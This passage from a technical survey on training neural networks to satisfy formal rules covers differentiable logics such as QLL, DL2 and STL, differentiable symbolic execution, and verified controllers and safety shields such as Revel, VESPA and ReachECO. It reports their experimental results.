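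QLL is not exactly idempotent, but the error is small and known. "A and A" exceeds A by (log 2)/p, which is 0.69 for p = 1 and 0.14 for p = 5. A larger p makes the logic more exact, but it also leaves very little gradient for the less violated part of a conjunction.

### Train, verify, retrain

For each training example, a typical program minimises

data loss + λ × (largest rule loss that PGD finds among the permitted inputs).

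The logic translates only the postcondition into a loss, while the precondition defines the region that PGD searches. In the 2025 framework by Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, this region can be any box with separate lower and upper limits for each input, which suits controllers whose sensor readings have physical limits.

Continuous verification is a cycle in which engineers train a network on a rule loss, run a verifier on the same rule and train again if the proof fails. PGD searches for inputs that violate the rule during training, so the cycle doesn't need counterexamples from the verifier. The loss and the property given to the verifier must express the same rule, but they can easily differ if engineers write one in Python and the other in the verifier's input format.

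Vehicle, the language from the example of the car in a cross-wind, addresses this problem. An engineer writes the specification once. Vehicle checks that it is well formed, then translates it into a loss for training, questions for a verifier and code for a proof checker such as Agda. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) includes a specification of about 60 lines for a classifier of handwritten digits. It requires the correct label to keep the top score under every perturbation of at most ε that leaves a valid image. The first 23 lines define QLL, so a user could switch to another logic without changing the requirement.

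### The 2026 experiments

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, compared QLL with DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics. They trained small convolutional networks five times for each combination of rule and logic, with the same settings for every logic. They then checked a random sample of test images with the verifier Marabou, run through Vehicle, with a limit of 30 seconds per check.

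The table covers two of their rules: ordinary robustness on MNIST at ε = 0.2, and the clothing and footwear rule at ε = 0.1. "Own attack" is the share of test images on which a PGD attack using the training logic failed to break the rule. "QLL attack" is the same share when the attack uses QLL's loss instead. All figures are average percentages.

| Rule | Training | Clean accuracy | Own attack | QLL attack | Verified | Undecided |
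|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Data only | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| | Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| | STL, ν = 5 | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| | QLL, p = 5 | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| Clothing and footwear | Data only | 87.4 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | STL, ν = 1 | 87.0 | 99.8 | 58.3 | 28.4 | 34.4 |
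| | QLL, p = 1 | 84.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 2.0 |

QLL had the highest verified share for both rules. Its clean accuracy was 1.5 points lower on MNIST and 3 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than that of training on data alone. On the clothing rule, DL2's verified share would have been only 67.6% even if every undecided check had succeeded.

The robustness results varied widely between runs. QLL's 46.0% has a standard deviation of 23.2 points, and DL2's 10.4% has one of 21.6, which is consistent with one good run and four near zero. Gödel and the other three fuzzy logics had no verified images. QLL's figure is low compared with certified training. Jovanović and colleagues used interval bounds to prove 86.8% of MNIST images robust at the larger radius of 0.3, though on a different network.

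The attack columns show that a test can be very misleading when it uses the same loss as the training. Networks trained with Gödel logic withstood an attack using the Gödel loss on 94.7% of images, but withstood the QLL attack on only 0.3%. The Gödel loss is flat wherever the rule holds, so the attack starts with no gradient to follow and often fails to move. Using a different loss for the attack removes most of the overestimate, but not all of it. Networks trained with DL2 withstood the QLL attack on 61.8% of clothing images, about twice the share for which Marabou could prove the rule.

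QLL did better partly because its loss keeps a gradient after the rule holds, which matters a great deal however a logic translates "and". The evidence comes from another rule in the study, which requires only that the correct class score above a fixed threshold. This rule contains no "and" or "or", so STL and QLL give identical losses, and DL2 differs only by cutting the loss off at zero, which removes the gradient once the rule holds. Marabou verified 93.4% of MNIST images for both STL and QLL, against 24.2% for DL2. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that this effect may overshadow the others.

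They also suggest that QLL benefits from approximating the true maximum and minimum, but the evidence for this is weaker. On the clothing rule, the softest setting, p = 1, had the highest verified share, while settings from 2 to 10 reached between 87% and 90%. On photographs of dice, STL and QLL were almost level on a rule against predicting two opposite faces at once, with best results of 82.4% and 82.9%. No logic did well on the stricter rule, which requires exactly one face from each pair. QLL reached 14.7%, and DL2 reached 3.2%, below the 6.2% for training on data alone. The test set had only 68 photographs.

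An earlier experiment cast doubt on shadow-lifting as a guide to choosing a logic. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, in *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models* (2024), trained a classifier of traffic signs to give each group of related signs a total probability that is either very high or very low. Gödel logic, which lacks shadow-lifting, did best, raising the share of cases that met the rule from 22.15% to 99.39%, compared with 84.12% for DL2. Clean accuracy fell from 56.73% to 34.76%, a much larger drop than in the QLL experiments. These figures come from tests, not proofs, so they do not show which logic would have helped a verifier.

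Improving a network's test results does not necessarily make it easier to verify. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) describes a small robot car's network trained to find the centre of a Lego road in images 112 pixels wide. Training with a Gödel loss made the network obey a robustness rule much more often in tests, but none of the verifiers tried produced a proof. Several did not support the network's operations, and one returned "unknown". Another tool computed bounds on the predicted position, but for a perturbation of 0.01 the bounds covered the entire image, with or without the Gödel loss.

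### What a low loss establishes

DL2 comes with a theorem that its loss is zero exactly when the rule holds. Training can reach zero at a single input, as in the dress example, but Capucci and colleagues point out that it does not do so over a whole training set. The theorem does not cover small positive values. Suppose the average loss over 1,000 images is 0.01. One image might break the rule by 10 while the other 999 obey it, or all 1,000 might break it by 0.01. The rule holds for 99.9% of the images in the first case and for none in the second.

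QLL's loss can be misleading even at a single input, because its operations are smoothed. The smoothed "and" is never below the true maximum, so a value of zero or less shows that both parts hold there. The smoothed "or" is never above the true minimum, so it can be negative even when both parts fail. For example, if both fail by 0.1, the loss of their "or" is −0.59 with p = 1. Flinkow and colleagues list the lack of a general bound between the loss and the exact rule as their main theoretical gap.

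Capucci and colleagues proved a different kind of result, which they call adequacy. They built a system of proofs in which each proof has a strength instead of being simply valid or invalid. The starting statements get their strengths from the network's outputs, and each step of a proof combines the strengths before it. The degree to which a rule is provable is the greatest strength that any proof of it can reach. For a fixed network, training example and input, the theorem states that

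degree of provability = e^(−loss).

The dress rule has a degree of 0.10 when both parts fail (a loss of 2.31) and 1.99 when both hold (a loss of −0.69). Every value of the loss now has a logical meaning, and every reduction makes the rule more provable in this sense. A degree of at least 1 means that the rule holds in the ordinary sense if the degree is computed with the exact maximum and minimum. Training uses smoothed versions of these operations, which make the threshold only approximate.

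The theorem covers propositional rules, which combine a finite number of statements. A rule can include "for every footwear class", which abbreviates a finite "and", but not "for every perturbation of at most ε", because there are infinitely many perturbations. Training handles perturbations outside the logic and uses PGD to search for the worst input. So even a perfect loss at the input PGD returns doesn't prove that the rule holds in the rest of the region. Capucci and colleagues plan to extend the logic to statements about infinitely many cases.

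A low loss does not guarantee that the rule holds. It can show that the rule holds at a particular input, if the logic is exact enough there, but showing that it holds across a whole region still requires a verifier. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan contrast rule losses with network layers that enforce rules by design, and they propose combining differentiable logics with certified training.

### Machine-checked losses

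The translation from rule to loss can contain mistakes, in the mathematics or in the code. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) defines a common language in which each logic is a different way of assigning numbers to the same formulas. Affeldt and colleagues wrote a version of this language in the proof checker Coq and used it to test published claims about DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics.

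They found and fixed errors in earlier work and filled gaps in the proofs of shadow-lifting. They also gave the first proof that STL is sound for formulas without "not", meaning that any such formula with the value for "true" really is true. Soundness fails when "not" is included. An extended version, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), also proves that STL's "and" approaches the minimum degree of truth as ν grows. It gives DL2 a formal system of proof rules and shows that the system is sound.

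Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, extended the proof to the training code. They worked in Isabelle, another proof checker, with rules about finite sequences of events, such as not tipping a cup until it is above the bowl. Their loss smooths the maximum and minimum with the same log-sum-exp formulas as QLL, with a parameter γ in place of 1/p. They proved that the loss tends to zero as γ tends to zero exactly when the sequence obeys the rule, and that their formula for the loss's slope is correct.

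Isabelle then generated the program for the loss and its slope, and Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot connected it to PyTorch, a standard library for training networks. When they examined earlier hand-written code, they found that its version of "not equal" differed from the definition in the accompanying paper. It also lacked part of the loss for "until", so its developers could not test rules that used "until". The generated code avoids such mismatches, but it still uses rounded numbers where the proof uses real numbers.

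## How does training work when the network sits inside ordinary program code?

In many systems, ordinary code acts on the network's output and the requirement concerns what happens afterwards, whereas a rule about a classifier's scores concerns the network alone. A thermostat program, for example, might compare a network's output with a threshold and then switch the heating on or off, so the room temperature depends on the network's weights only through that comparison. For the car in the cross-wind, Daggitt and colleagues worked out by hand a rule that the network had to obey. Other methods train the network directly against the requirement on the whole program.

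### Branches hide the gradient

Yang and Chaudhuri illustrate the difficulty with a short program. The input x lies between −5 and 5, a network computes y from x, and the code then takes one of two branches:

if y ≤ 1, then z = x + 10; otherwise z = x − 5.

The specification requires z to be at most 1. In the branch for y ≤ 1, z is between 5 and 15, which is always unsafe. In the other branch, z is between −10 and 0, which is always safe. The program therefore meets its specification exactly when the network's output y exceeds 1 for every permitted x.

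Gradient descent cannot detect this. Suppose x = 0 and y = 0.9, so z = 10. A small change in a weight might move y to 0.91, but z stays at 10, so the slope is zero. If y passes 1, z drops to −5. The loss is flat on both sides of the jump, so its slope never points towards the safe branch. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) explains that the zero slope is mathematically correct, not a software fault, because a branch that does not run has no effect on the output. The system in Sheneman's *Differentiate the Evaluator, Not the Program* (2026) also computes exact gradients only along the path a program took.

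One remedy is to blend the two branches, shifting weight gradually from one to the other as y passes 1. At x = 0 and y = 1, an equal blend gives z = 2.5. The blend has a useful slope near the threshold, but the real program never outputs 2.5, and blending requires running both branches every time. The width of the transition also matters, because a wide one gives weak slopes and a narrow one gives almost no slope away from the threshold.

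*Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation* (2026) proposes replaying the program along alternative branches of operations such as max and collecting a gradient from each replay. That would not help here, because z = x − 5 does not depend on the weights either.

Interval bounds have the same problem. If y may lie on either side of 1, standard abstract interpretation runs both branches and merges the results into one interval, here from −10 to 15. Both endpoints depend only on x, so their slopes with respect to the weights are zero.

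### Sampling paths through the program

Symbolic execution handles each branch separately. It runs a program on symbols that stand for arbitrary inputs instead of on particular values. For each path, it records a path condition, which collects the outcomes of all the branch tests along that path, and expresses each variable in terms of the inputs (*Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics*, 2026). In the example, one path has the condition y ≤ 1 and the result x + 10, and the other has the condition y > 1 and the result x − 5.

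The number of paths through a program can grow exponentially, so a thermostat program that chooses between two branches in each of 20 steps has 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. Yang and Chaudhuri's method, Differentiable Symbolic Execution (DSE), therefore samples paths at random. It tracks an interval for each variable, and at each branch it picks a side with a probability equal to that side's share of the tested variable's interval.

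Suppose the network's output y lies between −2 and 2, and the program takes the unsafe branch when y ≤ 1. That part of the interval has length 3 out of 4, so DSE takes the unsafe branch with probability 0.75 and the safe one with probability 0.25. These probabilities are useful for training because they change smoothly with the weights, whereas the program's choice of branch switches abruptly. They don't predict how often the program would take each branch in use.

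Let pᵢ be the probability of path i and Uᵢ a measure of how unsafe it is, with Uᵢ = 0 for a safe path. DSE replaces the worst-case safety loss C with the average

C# = Σ pᵢUᵢ.

Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule gives a gradient with two parts:

∇C# = Σ pᵢ∇Uᵢ + Σ Uᵢ∇pᵢ.

The sum with ∇Uᵢ makes the individual paths safer. The sum with ∇pᵢ makes the unsafe paths less likely. To estimate these sums without listing a million paths, DSE uses the identity ∇p = p∇log p, which turns the whole gradient into an average over sampled paths of

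∇U + U∇log p.

REINFORCE, a standard estimator in reinforcement learning, has only the term with ∇log p. DSE also needs the other term because the loss on a given path can depend on the weights.

In the example, DSE measures an entirely unsafe interval by its distance from the safe region plus 1. The interval from 5 to 15 is 4 away from the safe limit of 1, so U = 5 and C# = 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. The network has no influence on z within the unsafe branch, so ∇U is zero and all of the gradient comes from the probability. If y lies between a and b, that probability is

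p = (1 − a)/(b − a).

At a = −2 and b = 2, the slope of p is −1/16 with respect to a and −3/16 with respect to b, so gradient descent raises both limits of the interval. Raising both by 0.4 lowers p to 0.65 and C# to 3.25. Once a exceeds 1, the program can no longer enter the unsafe branch and the loss is zero.

### Safety as a two-player game

The aim is still to minimise the data loss Q(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ 0. Yang and Chaudhuri replace C with C# and treat the problem as a game:

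max over λ ≥ 0 of min over θ of Q(θ) + λC#(θ).

One player chooses the weights θ to make the total small, and the other chooses the penalty λ to make it large. If the program is unsafe, the second player's best response is the largest λ allowed. If C# is zero, λ has no effect on the total, and the second player sets it to zero.

The algorithm trains a network for the current λ, updates λ using the networks found so far, and repeats. The theory requires that the weight player be allowed to answer with a mixture, which is a program that picks one of the trained networks at random before each run. The algorithm stops when the value of the best reply to the current mixture and the value of the best reply to the average λ differ by less than a chosen tolerance. It then keeps only the network with the largest share of the mixture.

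The convergence result assumes that each round of training finds the best weights for its λ, which gradient descent on a neural network does not guarantee. The experiments also appear simpler than the theory, since Yang and Chaudhuri give their training loss as Q + C#, which amounts to fixing λ at 1.

### What DSE learned

The original DiffAI cannot handle general conditional statements, so Yang and Chaudhuri extended it into a baseline called DiffAI+. DiffAI+ splits the input range into 100 boxes and merges the intervals after every branch, while DSE starts from a single box that covers the whole input range and samples 50 paths. After training, Yang and Chaudhuri measured the provably safe portion, which is the share of a program's symbolic paths that a sound check proves safe.

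They first tried five small program patterns, training on the safety loss alone. The networks came in three sizes, with about 33,000, over 500,000 and over 2 million parameters. The ranges below cover all three sizes.

| Pattern | Role of the network's output | DiffAI+ | DSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chooses the branch; each branch returns a constant | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Chooses the branch; the result depends on x | 0.0 | 0.70–0.78 |
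| 3 | Also sets the result in one branch; the other is safe | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | Also sets the result in the unsafe branch | 0.0–0.58 | 0.76–0.97 |
| 5 | Also sets the result in one branch; the other is unsafe | 0.0 | 1.0 |

DiffAI+ succeeds on pattern 3 because training only has to improve the result within one branch. It fails on patterns 1 and 2 because it has no gradient. In pattern 5, z must lie between −5 and 0, but one branch sets it to −10. DiffAI+ merges the branches, so its result always includes −10, and no gradient moves it away from that value. DSE can instead make that branch less likely.

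DSE, too, can get stuck on Pattern 4. The program is safe if y ≤ −1 and otherwise returns 2 + y², which is too large for every y. Lowering that value moves y towards 0 and away from the threshold, and some runs stayed there. Yang and Chaudhuri attribute the 0.58 for DiffAI+ to lucky starting weights. Training took about 20 seconds per program, with little difference between the smallest and largest networks.

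The four control tasks were closer to real programs. The networks learned from example decisions, while the safety loss covered the whole program. The table gives results for three tasks with the smallest and largest training sets. Lower test data loss means a better match to the examples.

| Task | Examples | Safe portion: DiffAI+ | Safe portion: DSE | Data loss: DiffAI+ | Data loss: DSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
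| Thermostat | 200 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Aircraft collision | 150 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| | 7,500 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Racetrack | 200 | 0.0 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| | 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

In Racetrack, the most telling case, two vehicles must avoid the walls and each other, but the examples come from a planner that accounts only for the walls. More examples from this planner cannot teach the networks to keep the vehicles apart, so that information has to come from the safety loss.

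These networks were small, with between 4,500 and 9,000 parameters, and the programs looped 15 or 20 times. DSE took less than an hour on the thermostat, less than 90 minutes on the aircraft task and about 13 hours on Racetrack. DiffAI+ took longer on all three.

The fourth task, Cartpole, is to balance a pole on a moving cart. In a version that limited the pole's angle over 10 steps, the provably safe portion was 0.67 with data alone, 0.62 with DiffAI+ and 0.78 with DSE. Yet all 100 simulated runs of each program were safe, so part of the unproved portion may come from loose intervals rather than real failures.

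### A training loss of zero proves nothing

If the exact average C# is zero, the program is provably safe. But training only estimates C# from sampled paths. An unsafe path with a probability of 0.001 has about a 95% chance of not appearing in 50 samples, and the estimated loss can then be zero. This happened in some runs on pattern 2, which settled at a loss of zero while a tiny part of the output interval still led into the unsafe branch.

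Yang and Chaudhuri therefore ran a sound interpreter on each finished program. It split the starting conditions into 10,000 boxes, or 160,000 for Cartpole, and bounded the program's behaviour from each one. This check proves the program safe only when the safe portion is 1, because a lower value, even 0.99, leaves some starting conditions unproved.

Using such small boxes during training can remove the gradient, because DSE can train the network only while its intervals cross the threshold. Suppose a small box of inputs gives a y between 0.2 and 0.9, all of which falls in the unsafe branch. The probability of that branch is then exactly 1, and a small change in the weights leaves it at 1. The result z doesn't depend on the weights either, so the gradient is zero and training makes no progress.

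The pattern experiments started close to this situation. The untrained networks output at most 1 on all inputs, so every real run took the branch for y ≤ 1. DSE could still learn, presumably because its loose intervals extended above 1.

The thermostat experiment showed this effect when Yang and Chaudhuri narrowed the range of starting temperatures from 60–64 degrees to 60–60.1. With 200 examples, DSE's safe portion was only 0.33, the same as with data alone. Doubling the loop to 40 steps caused a similar problem because repeated branching cuts the intervals into ever smaller pieces. DSE's safe portion was 0.36 with 200 examples, though it rose to 0.99 with 10,000. As with the tighter relaxations in certified training, a more precise analysis can prove more but give a worse training signal. Yang and Chaudhuri suggest adapting the precision during training but leave the method to future work.

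### Controllers written as programs

The learned part can also be a program. In 2023, researchers trained controllers made of if-then-else statements and linear formulas, in which only the numerical constants were trainable. One such controller steers an oscillator past an obstacle and into a target region within 120 time steps. It uses a single condition to switch between two linear rules, one that pushes the system away from the obstacle and another that then brings it to the target.

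The controller succeeded in every simulation, but the verifier could not prove that it always would. At each time step, the verifier encloses every state the system could be in, and small errors in these enclosures built up until the last one extended beyond the target. Searching for failed runs would not help, because there may be none.

The researchers therefore defined the loss on the enclosures, as the largest amount by which any enclosed state violates the specification. Reducing it to zero removes real failures and approximation errors alike. Their verifier was existing software that could not compute gradients, so they estimated the slope from small random changes νω to the parameters θ, much as PGPE does in certified training:

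slope ≈ [loss(θ + νω) − loss(θ − νω)] / 2ν × ω.

Each estimate requires two runs of the verifier, which is practical because such short programs are quick to verify. The method produced verified controllers for every system tested, though about half needed the training loop after failing the first check. The controllers blend their branches smoothly, and the verifier analyses this blended version, so the smoothing causes no mismatch between the trained program and the verified one.

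### A network that corrects hand-written code

*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to internet traffic. A hand-written algorithm, TCP Cubic, sets a window W that limits how much data a computer may have in transit. In Orca, an existing system, a neural network takes measurements of the connection and outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and the code changes the window to 2²ᵃ × W. The network can therefore set the window anywhere from a quarter to four times W.

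C3 adds rules to Orca's training. For instance, if delays have been long for several steps, the window must not grow. At each step, the verifier pushes an interval of delays through the network and the formula for the window. The share of the resulting interval that obeys the rule becomes part of the reward. If the window could change by anything from −30 to +10, the share is 0.75. Reinforcement learning does not need to differentiate the reward, so the surrounding code can contain any operation the verifier can bound. But the share is zero whenever the whole interval breaks the rule, whether by a little or a lot.

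Yang and colleagues divided the range of delays into 50 pieces at every step. With C3, the verifier proved the long-delay rule for 54–69% of the pieces, compared with 24–44% for Orca. Each proof covers an interval of delays, but only the values of the other inputs observed at that moment. Yang and colleagues say that full certification is unlikely in practice, because training rarely finds the best possible weights and uses a fixed balance between performance and safety. Even so, on links with large buffers, the 95th-percentile delay was 29–78% shorter with C3 than with Orca.

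C3's rules concern one decision at a time. For rules about whole trajectories, the enclosures widen with every step, so *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) lengthens the horizon gradually. The goal is a controller that the verifier can prove safe for k steps before training moves on to step k + 1, and the verifier keeps checking the earlier steps. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) also verify throughout training in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*. They aim for controllers simple enough for a fast, approximate verifier to check during operation, and they tested the approach on models of a quadrotor and a unicycle.

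### Decision trees and local patches

Two methods from November 2026 avoid differentiating through the verifier. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) trains decision trees, which choose an action by comparing one input at a time with a threshold. The verifier can cut a box of states exactly along these thresholds, so the tree chooses a single action in each piece. If a piece later becomes unsafe, VESPA traces it back several steps, because acting at the time of the failure would be too late. Half of the new training runs start from these earlier states. A retrained tree replaces the old one only if the verifier can prove at least as much about it, which prevents one repair from undoing another.

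On a task in which a car must reach a hilltop within 200 steps, none of the 12 original trees passed verification. VESPA produced a verified tree in 53 of 60 runs. The same loop without counterexamples produced one in 46, so much of the gain came from retraining and checking again. When the runs were paired, only VESPA succeeded in 11 pairs and only the simpler loop succeeded in 4.

On Cartpole, VESPA raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 without counterexamples. It never proved all 200 steps safe, usually because the verifier ran out of memory. Testing would be a poor substitute for proof because it can miss rare failures. König and colleagues found one tree with a nearly perfect average score that failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states.

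*SMC-ES* (2026) uses a similar loop but does not remove that limitation. It adds failing scenarios to the training set and checks each new controller statistically, so the result holds up to chosen error and confidence thresholds but is not proven for every case.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) repair controllers with exact patches instead of retraining them. They train the controllers by gradient descent, then convert them into digital circuits that assign one action to each cell of a grid of states. When verification fails, ReachECO searches backwards for a step at which a different action would still avoid the danger. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver then looks for one set of actions that satisfies all the repairs, and the patch changes only the chosen cells.

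This gives the repair loop guarantees that gradient descent lacks. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns is safe for the stated horizon. They also prove that the procedure always stops when there are finitely many cells and actions, although it may return "unknown". If it searches all the actions, it finds a repair whenever one can be proved safe using its approximate model of the motion.

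In a task where a car must not hit the vehicle ahead, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. It took about 2 seconds when given the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, and 19 seconds without that set. When given the set, it changed the action in 8% of the cells. A loop that retrained the same kind of controller on counterexamples took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97% of the cells.

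In another task, a controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs but did not pass verification until 39 cells were changed. The simulated car almost never entered some of these cells, so the repair may have removed rare real failures or only false alarms from the verifier. All the systems had few dimensions, and Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the main challenge, since both verification and the search for repairs become harder.

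## Can a system be kept within its rules throughout training?

Most of the methods so far establish properties of the final network. That is too late for a physical robot that learns by trying out movements. Two constructions can cover every version of the network during training. A shield checks each action before the system carries it out. An output layer turns whatever the network computes into an answer that the rules permit. Neither needs a proof about the network, so both work with any weights, including the random initial ones.

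### Safe exploration and static shields

In reinforcement learning, the environment is in some state s, such as a car's position and speed. A policy chooses an action a, such as a push on the accelerator. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a cost (or a reward). To find a policy with a low total cost, the learner has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not know. Exploration is safe if no version of the policy brings the system into an unsafe state.

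Many methods aim to keep a system within its rules only on average or with high probability. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, require this even in the worst case. They assume a worst-case model of the environment, P#. For a state s and an action a, P#(s, a) is a set that contains every state that could come next. A policy is safe if, under P#, its actions can never lead from a starting state to an unsafe one.

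Earlier researchers met this requirement with static shields. Before training, they built a set of provably safe policies. During training, a monitor blocked any action that none of these policies could take, and a safe policy acted instead. According to Anderson and colleagues, these methods had worked only for small, finite sets of actions. A shield that never changes can also restrict the learner far more than safety requires.

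Suppose a robot moves along a platform and must not go beyond position 1. It starts between 0 and 0.2. Each step changes its position by the chosen action plus a disturbance of at most 0.1, so P#(s, a) is the interval from s + a − 0.1 to s + a + 0.1. The shield is the simple rule

g(s) = 0.1 − 0.5s.

Under this rule, the next position lies between 0.5s and 0.5s + 0.2. Working forward from the start, a verifier computes that the robot can reach 0.3, then 0.35, and so on, but never more than 0.4. The interval from 0 to 0.4 is therefore an inductive invariant, which we call φ.

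A neural network f now proposes the actions. At position 0.2, it proposes a move of 0.1. The next position will be between 0.2 and 0.4, which is inside φ, so the robot makes the move. If the network proposes 0.3 instead, the next position could be between 0.4 and 0.6, so the monitor blocks the move and the shield acts, with g(0.2) = 0. In both cases the robot stays inside φ, and the same argument applies at the next step.

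The robot is safe, but it can never get past 0.4, even though a move to 0.6 would be harmless. If its task is at position 0.8, no amount of training will help. (The interval from 0 to 1 is also an invariant for this shield, but a verifier that works forward from the starting positions does not look that far.)

### Revel: a shield that learns

Revel, the system that Anderson and colleagues built, uses the same kind of policy but updates the shield during training. The policy is

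h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) lies inside φ, and g(s) otherwise.

Engineers supply a first shield g with a proof that it is safe. Revel then repeats three steps.

In the lift step, Revel trains a neural network f to imitate the current shield and combines the two in a policy h. Imitation gives the network a reasonable starting point, and the network can represent behaviour that the shield cannot.

In the update step, reinforcement learning changes the weights of f to reduce the cost. The shield and the invariant do not change, and the safety of h depends only on them, so h is safe to run with every version of the network.

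**Project.** Among the shields it can prove safe, Revel looks for the one that behaves most like the improved policy. Suppose the network now steers the robot toward the far end of the platform, and the new shield has the form c − 0.5s. Imitation alone would set c to 0.6, which could carry the robot over the edge. The verifier can prove every value of c from 0.1 to 0.4 safe, so Revel sets c to 0.4. The new shield is 0.4 − 0.5s, and its invariant runs from 0 to 1. The network's move of 0.3 from position 0.2 is now allowed.

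Real tasks need more flexible shields, so Revel divides the states into regions with flat boundaries and uses one linear rule in each. In the project step, it repeatedly cuts a region in two, fits a linear rule to each half and keeps the split if the new rules imitate the policy better. While fitting a rule, it alternates between a gradient step and a correction that moves the coefficients back into a box of safe values. To find this box, Revel starts with a box larger than the gradient step and trims it until abstract interpretation proves that every rule in it is safe.

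Revel never verifies a neural network. When the system acts, the monitor only needs f(s) for the current state, which takes one ordinary run of the network. In the project step, the network supplies examples of what to do, and the verifier deals only with linear rules. Avoiding network verification was essential in 2020. Anderson and colleagues report that the best verifiers could not verify any network from their benchmarks within half an hour.

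### Ten control tasks

Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten tasks, including driving, avoiding obstacles and balancing a pendulum. They wrote a worst-case model for each task by hand, replacing curved functions such as sines with straight-line upper and lower bounds. The safety requirements covered a limited number of time steps.

The experiments compared Revel with two learning methods that have no worst-case guarantee. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradients) is a standard method, used here with an added penalty for unsafe states. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) is designed for safe exploration, but limits violations only on average. Each method broke the safety requirement on 8 of the 10 tasks. The table gives the average number of violations per training run and the share of Revel's training time spent updating the shield.

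| Task | DDPG violations | CPO violations | Revel: time spent on the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 73.7% |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 90.8% |
| Road, 2D | 113.4 | 70.8 | 95.1% |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 93.0% |
| Noisy road, 2D | 107.4 | 0 | 96.5% |
| Obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 | 86.5% |
| Obstacle 2 | 96 | 118.6 | 83.2% |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 8.0% |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 4.9% |
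| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 78.5% |

Enforcing safety did not reduce performance much. Revel's final cost was similar to or better than DDPG's on 7 tasks and slightly worse on 2. It was better than CPO's on 4 tasks and slightly worse on 2.

Comparing Revel with a version that keeps the original, static shield tests the main idea of updating the shield. Updating gave better results on 4 of the 10 tasks, by a wide margin on noisy road and mountain car. In cruise control, where a car should follow another as closely as possible, the car with the static shield braked earliest. Revel's car got closer before slowing down and did not crash, while the DDPG and CPO cars braked too late and crashed.

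Updating the shield added computing time: about 7 hours on the two-dimensional noisy road, where training the network took about 16 minutes. Shield updates were quick only for the pendulum and cruise control, because their safety requirements are simple.

### Why a busy shield slows learning

When the shield overrides the network, the outcome does not depend on which action the network proposed. Under the first shield in the platform example, the robot at position 0.2 stays in place whether the network proposes 0.3 or 0.5. The loss is the same in both cases, so it gives no direction for changing the weights.

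Anderson and colleagues turned this into a bound on regret, which is how much more Revel's shields cost, on average over T rounds, than the best possible shield. Up to a constant factor, the expected regret is at most

σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ.

Here σ and β measure the noise and bias in the estimated gradients, ε is the error in the project step, and L limits how quickly the slope of the cost can change. The number ζ is an upper limit on the probability that the shield intervenes. Running more rounds shrinks 1/T, but the term Lζ remains, so a shield that intervenes often can keep the result far from the best one. A larger invariant reduces the number of interventions, which is a good reason to update the shield. The theorem assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which may not hold in real control tasks.

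The safety guarantee holds without this assumption, but only if the worst-case model includes everything that really happens. Revel's model is also fixed, so observations during training cannot correct it. Anderson and colleagues leave such corrections to future work and cite a 2019 method by Fulton and Platzer that updates its model while learning.

### Proving only the finished policy

A finished policy that has been verified needs no shield during use. König and colleagues give this as a reason for VESPA, their method for repairing decision trees, and point out that shielding only moves the verification problem to the shield. But VESPA does not make exploration safe. It starts with unsafe trees and deliberately begins many training runs in states that led to failures, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a physical machine.

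König and colleagues divided the starting positions in the hill-climbing task into small regions. Initially, the verifier could prove success for an average of 55.7% of these regions. After at most five rounds of VESPA, the figure was 99.6%, and the average score had risen from 84 to 92. Of the regions still without a proof, 98.6% contained an actual run that missed the goal.

On Cartpole, VESPA proved an average of at least 85.1 steps safe after two rounds, while the same loop without counterexamples took ten. However, its average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, compared with 477 for the loop without counterexamples. König and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because training runs ended after 200 steps, whereas the score counts up to 500.

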